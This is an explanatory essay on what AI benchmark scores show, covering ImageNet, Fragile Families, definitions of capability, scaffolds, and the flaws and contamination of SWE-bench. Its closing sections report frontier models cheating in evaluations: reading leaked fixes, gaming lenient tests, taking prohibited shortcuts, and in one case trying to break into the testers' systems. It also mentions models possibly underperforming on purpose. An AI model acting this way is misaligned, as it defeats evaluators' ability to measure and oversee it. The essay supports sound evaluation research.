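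The difficulty of the images depended on how the researchers chose them. For each photograph, they recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. They designed the new test set to match the original's selection frequencies. When they instead picked the photographs that workers agreed on most, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Average accuracy on the two new sets differed by about 14 points, although both contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

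In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so its selection frequency was partly luck. They compare the problem to flipping coins. If you flip many fair coins ten times each and keep only those that land heads every time, their records will be identical to those of coins that always land heads. But when you flip the fair coins again, they will land heads only about half the time. In the same way, some Flickr photographs had matched ImageNet's carefully filtered ones by luck.

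In a simplified version of their mathematics, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended mix of photographs, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. Here n is the number of workers per photograph, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. If α and β are both 2, then with ten workers per photograph, 71% of the test set has the intended mix and 29% resembles the unfiltered pool. With forty workers, the unfiltered share would fall to 9%.

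Engstrom and colleagues showed the pictures to forty new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first team had measured a slightly higher frequency for the new images. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from an error in rebuilding the test. Noise in a few workers' judgements had lowered every model's accuracy by about 8 points.

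### Why the ranking survived

The new test hardly changed the models' ranking. The few changes included near ties at the top, where the model originally ranked first came third and the one originally ranked fourth came first, although both scores rounded to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how accuracy can fall so far without disturbing the order. Give each AI model a skill s, and let the difficulty of the images vary around an average μ with a spread σ. Then

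accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Suppose that σ is 1, and that the skills of models A and B exceed the average difficulty by 1.3 and 1.1. They score 82% and 78%. If the average difficulty rises by 0.5, they score 71% and 66%. Both accuracies have changed a lot, but A is still ahead because the harder images affected both models.

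So changing the test can make "A classifies images with 82% accuracy" false while "A is better than B" remains true. But the argument assumes that a single skill determines how well a model does on every image. If A were better at recognising dogs and B at recognising vehicles, a test with more vehicles could reverse the order. Recht and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

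For image classification, the assumption seems to be roughly right. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study in which 16 models ranked in almost exactly the same order on other image benchmarks as on ImageNet. In another, six learning methods that had raised scores on ImageNet brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from it. These results support extrapolating rankings, but the large drops in accuracy count against extrapolating absolute scores. Rankings are less stable for language models used as agents, which do a wider range of work. Fable 5.2, for example, came first on the Intelligence Index but second on AutomationBench.

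Conceptualisation raises a different problem, whether ImageNet captures image classification at all. Its 1,000 categories include 90 breeds of dog that the organisers added to make the test harder. Each photograph has one official label, though about 20% could reasonably have more. To compensate, the contest allowed five guesses per image and gave credit if any of them matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" therefore count as correct. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no credit, even if the dog is sitting in a street with a mailbox and a sign in view.

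Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet was a sound way to track engineering progress because its rankings of models carried over to other tests. A company that wants to sort its customers' photographs could reasonably use ImageNet to choose between two models, but it would have to test the chosen model on those photographs to learn its error rate.

### From low scores to "this cannot be done"

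People also draw conclusions from failure. In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and eviction. The data came from a survey that had followed children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) reports that 160 teams submitted predictions. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly from before the child turned ten.

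The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, for material hardship. The best scores were 0.19 for grades and only 0.03 for whether the child's main carer would be laid off. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries.

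Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Only the first explanation would mean that nobody could do much better.

Generalisation is not the weak point here, because every entry still did badly when researchers resampled the test families. The winner for grades changed more than half the time, so the general level of the scores is more trustworthy than the ranking, which is the reverse of the situation with ImageNet.

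The predictability conditions are harder to meet. The teams used many different methods, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, which suggests that one more clever algorithm would not have helped much. But 4,242 families are few for 12,942 variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two possible sources of error:

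expected squared error = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y|X])²]

The first term is irreducible error, which comes from differences between people who look identical in the data X. The second is learning error, the gap between the prediction f̂(X) and the true average for such people. Despite its name, irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of variables, and better variables can lower it.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. A boy they call Charles had an average grade of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the best algorithm had predicted 3.15. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games, and no survey at age nine could have recorded this. A girl they call Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour and grandparents made sure she got to a good school, and the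 survey hadn't asked about them, though it could have.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve this. Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Measuring more variables for each family would reduce irreducible error, but it could increase learning error because the algorithm would have to learn far more combinations from the same number of families.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with much better data, in which researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. In one part, 147 participants used a survey of about 1,400 people. In the other, a smaller group used government records on the whole population, with about 4 million people to train on. The measure was F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the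 share of its positive predictions that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best model using government records scored 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises its score, but the survey model also made smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, which the government records did not show. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64, higher than the best model using millions of records. Sampling error was larger for the survey, where a test set of 395 people gave a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.83, than for the government records, where a test set of a million people gave an interval of 0.589 to 0.593.

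Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the failure was unavoidable. They simulated the chance involved in conceiving, in carrying a pregnancy to term and in contraceptive failure. Even a model given all the other information in the simulation could score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey data, depending on how many births come from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below this maximum, so these kinds of chance don't explain all of its errors. The true maximum may be lower, because the simulation left out other kinds of luck.

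The Fragile Families scores show that these life outcomes were hard to predict from this kind of survey with the methods of 2017. They don't show that life outcomes are unpredictable in general. Elsewhere, researchers predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties reached 0.53 on the same scale. Similarly, a low score for an AI model shows what the testers got out of it with one set-up. They need evidence from other serious attempts before they conclude that the model can't do the task.

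### From a score to a decision

Interpreting a score correctly is not enough to justify a decision based on it. In the Fragile Families Challenge, predictions of eviction were fairly accurate for families who were not evicted and poor for those who were. Because most families were not evicted, an algorithm could have a small average error while missing the families a housing agency wants to help. Using the score to allocate help would then fail the condition that a decision rule serve its purpose, even though the score was correct.

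The other two conditions concern fairness and side effects. A regulator's 60% cut-off could be unfair if some developers tested their models with search tools and others without. It could also do wider harm if developers chose weaker set-ups to stay below it. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that such objections to using a score need not undermine its interpretation. A regulator could abandon the cut-off and still accept that the exam measures how well models answer closed questions.

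### How well language-model benchmarks support their claims

For *Measuring what matters* (November 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their makers had connected scores to claims. The team began with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the AI model GPT-4o mini reduced them further to 522. The reviewers read those and kept the ones that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

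Reviewers answered the same questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it. A second reviewer checked 46 papers chosen at random. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About four benchmarks in ten therefore had a definition that most experts would accept. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. About a third compared AI models' scores with a human baseline, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

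These figures describe what benchmark makers documented, and a benchmark may support a conclusion that its makers never defended. The review also left out tests that companies released without going through a conference, including some that developers and regulators now rely on. But a buyer who wants to know whether a score supports a particular claim will often find that nobody has written down the argument for it.

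The review uses a popular benchmark, GSM8K, as an example. It consists of school math word problems, and a model gets credit if its final number matches the correct one. Its makers clearly described what the problems involve, wrote new ones instead of reusing old ones, and ran models several times to see how much the scores varied. Because a model might reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake, they also gave their models a calculator. But they didn't build the calculator into the benchmark, so other testers could get different scores by leaving it out.

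The reviewers judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics problems. They were less satisfied with it as a measure of "logical reasoning", because the problems also test reading comprehension and a score doesn't separate the two. For constructs as abstract as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane in also requiring a theory of what the construct is and how it relates to others, along with test questions that cover the behaviour the theory predicts. Psychologists have worked on such theories of human thinking for decades, but it isn't clear how far those theories apply to language models.

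## What it means to say a model can do something

In the paper that introduced GSM8K, the models could use a calculator, so that arithmetic slips would not hide correct reasoning. Cognitive scientists handle the same problem by separating performance, what someone does on one occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates this with language. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

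In these terms, a benchmark score records an AI model's performance, and its capability corresponds to competence.

### Succeeding if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that an AI model can do something if "trying" to do it would reliably lead to success. To explain why, they imagine a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may judge one vase correctly by luck, so we should show him many. He may also fail in a badly lit room despite having the ability. This suggests that Kevin has the ability if he reliably gets the answers right under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers understand capability this way.

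But Kevin could judge every vase correctly without being able to detect forgeries. He might have memorised the answers for these particular vases, or be picking out the most worn ones in a collection where those happen to be the fakes. Similarly, if a user tells an AI model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right sum without adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

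*An AI model can do X if there are background conditions in which, across many test questions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.*

The background conditions include the prompt, the tools and the scaffold. A model can "try" in this sense without having a will or an intention. A tester checks whether a model is trying by changing the question in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 to everything fails this check. A model that passes the check but gets the sum wrong has tried and failed.

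The tester then sets aside the outputs that were not attempts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and correctly answers 36 of the other 40. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures gives it 36%, but it succeeded in 90% of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a success rate among attempts when the model attempted only a narrow range of questions, since those may have been the easy ones.

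Their definition helps explain what safety training does. Developers train AI models on human preferences, partly so that the models refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly makes a model less likely to attempt a harmful task and leaves its ability to succeed intact, because a clever prompt or a little more training can often undo the refusals. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such tendencies propensities. More of a capability, such as skill at arithmetic, always helps performance, whereas a propensity, such as caution, can be too strong or too weak.

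The definition has trouble with a model trained so successfully that no prompt could make it even try to write hate speech. Most people would say this model can't write hate speech, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by also requiring that the model could realistically do something that would lead to success. Their check for trying is also hard to apply to translation, where almost any change to the input changes the task.

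*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, regardless of whether the model is trying. This is easier to measure, but a model that always refuses a task would look much like one that doesn't know how to do it. Anyone worried about misuse needs to tell the two apart, which is a good reason to keep "trying" in the definition despite its problems.

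### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to work out whether a failure reflects a lack of ability. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats in mid-air. Firestone concludes that they do know about gravity and may drop toys because of poor motor control. Researchers also taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, in case his vocal tract was all that kept him from speaking. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself.

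Firestone recommends giving machines the same consideration. Some image classifiers, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". No person would do this unprompted, but when Zhou and Firestone gave people a few labels from such a list, the people's choices matched the machine's more often than chance would predict.

Test conditions can also favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human participants often get instructions and practice, while AI models get neither. A model may be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Researchers sometimes overrate the humans too, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation".

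Even two AI models sometimes need different conditions for a fair comparison. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts on 100 problems. GPT-4o scored 97% with a prompt that imposed extra constraints and 93% with a simpler one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 scored 97% with the constrained prompt and 99% with the simpler one. These gaps are only a few answers, but GPT-5 also did better with the simpler prompt on the full benchmark, by 2.36 points. Harding and Sharadin would therefore let testers use the prompt that works best for each model, as long as it doesn't give away the answers.

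### How far the set-up moves a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, depending on the prompt and on a setting that controls randomness. These differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that prompts matter. The test has only 198 questions, which gives a score of 77% a margin of error of about 6 points, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much as runs with different ones.

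Changing the scaffold had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark, it moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on general office-style tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 points when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and 14 points when those runs counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap doesn't come only from how the scaffolds organised the work. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

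A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always improve a model's results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the model developers' own coding products with METR's default scaffolds and found that the products did not give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 longer time horizons.

The largest differences in scores came from the companies that host the models. According to The Decoder, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. Epoch AI found that some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and it counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment. The gap therefore reflected differences in hosting rather than in the model's knowledge of science.

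Testers also decide how long a model may work. In the UK AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
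| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The method was also lenient, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who needs a single answer to a new question has no such feedback, so the higher score overstates what the model would do for them.

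Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much AI can do. Tailoring the scaffold to each model makes the models harder to compare and risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

### Borderline cases

Suppose an AI model solves a type of problem with only one of twenty prompts. It has the capability under the conditional analysis, because one suitable set of conditions is enough. The capability may be of little use to a customer who doesn't know the prompt, but a developer worried about misuse has to assume somebody will find it.

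When a model succeeds at a task only with a better scaffold, whether the model can do the task depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network and treat the scaffold as a background condition, though they would call a very complex scaffold part of a new model. Testers can avoid the problem by naming the whole system they tested. This also helps with content filters, because a product whose filter blocked every harmful answer would be unable to give one, even though the model inside it would still have the ability.

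Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a different model, because it alters the network itself. But if very little extra training is enough to bring out a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to bring out by the amount of computing needed. There is no obvious point at which bringing out an old ability becomes teaching a new one. For a company that publishes its model's weights, the cost of the training probably matters more than this distinction, since anyone who can afford the training can do it.

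A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts isn't reliable. Even a program that picks words at random would eventually produce any given correct answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) deals with this by setting a minimum probability of success, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. The right minimum depends on the use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

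1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. This doesn't help a patient who asks about a drug dose and can't tell which of 300 answers is right. A hacker may need only one success, and will usually notice when an attack has worked. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 1% success rate would meet that standard in about one in a thousand sets of five attempts, so the rule screens out flukes but would also miss the capability that the hacker could use.

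### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. In the same way, a person could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

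No one could build such a machine from ordinary matter. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation has 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

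The machine does have a capability, as Block accepts. A smaller example is a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. It would pass Harding and Sharadin's check for trying, because its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, and it would get every two-digit sum right. Harding and Sharadin say much the same about Kevin, who could fairly claim to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence.

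A test of behaviour can show that a system gives the right answers, but not that it understands them. Whether the difference matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that retrieves working instructions for making a poison is as dangerous as one that works them out, but a laboratory that wants new discoveries can't use a model that only retrieves old ones. AI models have memorised answers to only some of the questions people ask them, so new questions can help distinguish retrieval from a more general ability.

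### When a failure is informative

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. A reliable success therefore shows that the model has the capability, provided that leaked answers, faulty tests or cheating don't explain the result. Testers can never try every prompt and scaffold, so a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed under the conditions tested, and any conclusion that it can't do something is provisional.

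Some failures are still good evidence that a model lacks an ability. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. They easily learned to judge whether shapes touched, or whether one enclosed another, so they could evidently process the pictures and give answers in the required form. The most likely explanation was therefore that this kind of network was bad at recognising sameness.

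With a language model, testers would first check that it attempted the task and that no technical error spoiled the run. They would then try prompts and scaffolds suited to that model, perhaps with some fine-tuning, and raise the token limit until its score stopped improving. On TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at the largest limit, so their failures are weak evidence of what they can't do. On a simulated cyberattack, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, while newer models got much further. The researchers think it had probably reached the limit of its ability, though a different scaffold might have taken it further. Models may also notice that they are being tested, or may underperform on purpose, so even a careful test can underestimate them.

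The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the highest success rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all five attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%. After 100 straight failures, it could still be as high as 3%. A developer who wants to rule out the hacker's one-in-a-hundred success would need about 300 straight failures on that task, and the result would hold only for the set-up tested.

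## High scores without the ability: leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating

Contamination raises benchmark scores because a model can recall answers it saw in training. Faulty tests can move scores either way, since they may reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Cheating also raises scores. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers built it. Looking up an answer during the test counts as cheating, but recalling one from training does not.

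All of these problems have affected SWE-bench, the benchmark in which AI models repair real software.

### How SWE-bench marks a repair

Programmers report software faults on the website GitHub in posts called issues. Someone then writes a repair and usually adds tests to confirm that it works. SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, builds its tasks from these records in 12 open-source projects. The AI model gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to fix the fault without seeing the tests. Its repair counts only if it passes all of them, including tests that failed on the old code because of the fault and tests that already passed, which check that the model broke nothing else.

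Programmers wrote the tests for each SWE-bench task to confirm one particular repair, so a different repair that works just as well may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any one of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might fail valid repairs and 38.3% for vague descriptions. After dropping 68.3% of the tasks, OpenAI chose 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI still warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

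### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only six points in the six months to February 2026, from 74.9% to 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

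One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code that can also draw diagrams of a program. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show each variable's data type when the programmer has noted it in the code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model could produce the requested diagrams but give its function a different name, and the tests would fail with an error before checking any diagrams.

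OpenAI also found signs of leaked answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web software Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting with this name around version 4.1.

To check more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in SWE-bench Verified. Each model could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its questions hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

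### A ceiling near 84%

If 59.4% of the 138 tasks were flawed, that makes about 82 tasks. If no model could solve these fairly, the highest fair score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

A score of 80.9% means about 404 tasks solved, which left only about 14 sound tasks to solve. Part of the slowdown in scores over those six months came from the test, but someone watching them might have concluded that AI was getting better at programming more slowly. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors, which would have put the ceiling at 90% or higher. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

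Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the ceiling in April 2026, scoring 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion of the release, had assumed scores would level off well below 100% and wasn't sure 93.9% was possible. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418 sound tasks, it must also have passed about 50 of the 82 flawed ones.

The model may have guessed what the tests required, since a good programmer can often predict what a project would call a new function. OpenAI's engineers may also have been too pessimistic when they described some tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. Or the model may have remembered the answers. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the model's system card, Anthropic removed tasks that showed signs of memorisation, and the improvement remained however strictly it set the filter. Memorisation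 therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, although a filter can only remove the cases it detects.

### How many points leaked answers are worth

A model that can recite some answers might have solved those tasks anyway. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much familiarity helps by disguising the software without changing what it does. The researchers reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it. The tested models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

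Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on tasks newer than the models to check whether disguised code is harder to work with. The models needed more steps, but their scores held up, so the drop on the older tasks probably came from losing familiar cues. Familiarity with the code is a broader advantage than having memorised the repair. A programmer who has worked on Django for years also finds faults in it faster, but a company that wants help with its private code wouldn't benefit from that familiarity.

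*BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) instead estimated which repairs had been in a model's training data and removed those tasks. This cut the ten best entries' success rate on medium-difficulty tasks by more than a fifth, but the effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025. These figures are rough because the remaining tasks may have been harder for other reasons. Still, they suggest that newer models depend much less on leaked answers, even though they can recite some of them.

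Benchmark questions sometimes contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual check of the original SWE-bench in which the issue or its comments contained the solution for about a third of successful repairs.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages, and each comes with a written list of requirements as well as the issue. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cautions that contamination doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tasks are also longer and harder. Within eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%.

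Some models had found the answers in the test itself. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that each task's files included the project's full history, including the original fix, and that Claude models had been reading it. The finding came from Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. But Artificial Analysis gave a similar reason for dropping SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

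In July, OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation less than five months after making it.

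Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, and some had requirements that the model had no way to discover. Others had misleading descriptions. One specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Some tests were also so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

If models had failed every broken task, the best score could not have exceeded about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and copied answers would explain others. The flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified mostly made models look worse than they were, but those in SWE-bench Pro could also make them look better.

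### Outside audits in both directions

Researchers outside the AI companies have since audited both benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests. They ran two AI models on each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that a reasonable, correct repair could fail. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro.

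On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 failed repairs. Of these, 61% passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each entry, or up to 12 percentage points. They treat this as an upper limit because looser tests also let through bad repairs. When they forced the AI model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed repairs passed.

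In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined repairs that had passed. An AI agent compared each repair with the task's description and wrote new tests for anything it suspected the repair had missed. The researchers kept only the new tests that the original human repair passed, and a second agent removed any that required more than the description did. About a third of the passing repairs failed at least one of the remaining tests.

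| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Original success rate | Success rate after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Past repairs on GitHub | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Past repairs on GitHub | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | Newly written | 45.7% | 25.8% |

In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that a compressed file was smaller than another version of it, but not that it could still be opened. One model's repair passed by cutting the end off a valid file, which made it smaller but useless.

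These audits used different models and set-ups, so their corrections can't be added together. For SWE-bench Verified, one correction would raise scores by up to 12 points and the other would lower them by about 6, so someone who sees a score of 80% doesn't know which way to adjust it. The project's maintainers might also reject a repair that meets every stated requirement.

### Cheating in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

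The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, within rules that limit what it may do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how often models tried to find the string by a shortcut the rules prohibited, though nobody had prompted them to cheat.

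An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's actions and any available reasoning. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower limits.

All five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The more capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model tried to break into AISI's testing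 systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand and say that, to the best of their knowledge, no model got away with cheating in those results, though they can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also an unreliable guide. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote none for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating.

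How much cheating inflates a score depends heavily on the test. When Hamin and Edelman searched their centre's past records in 2025, they found successful cheating in well under 1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, but in 4.8% of runs on an internal hacking benchmark. Both rates are minimums. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so much that the results were hard to interpret.

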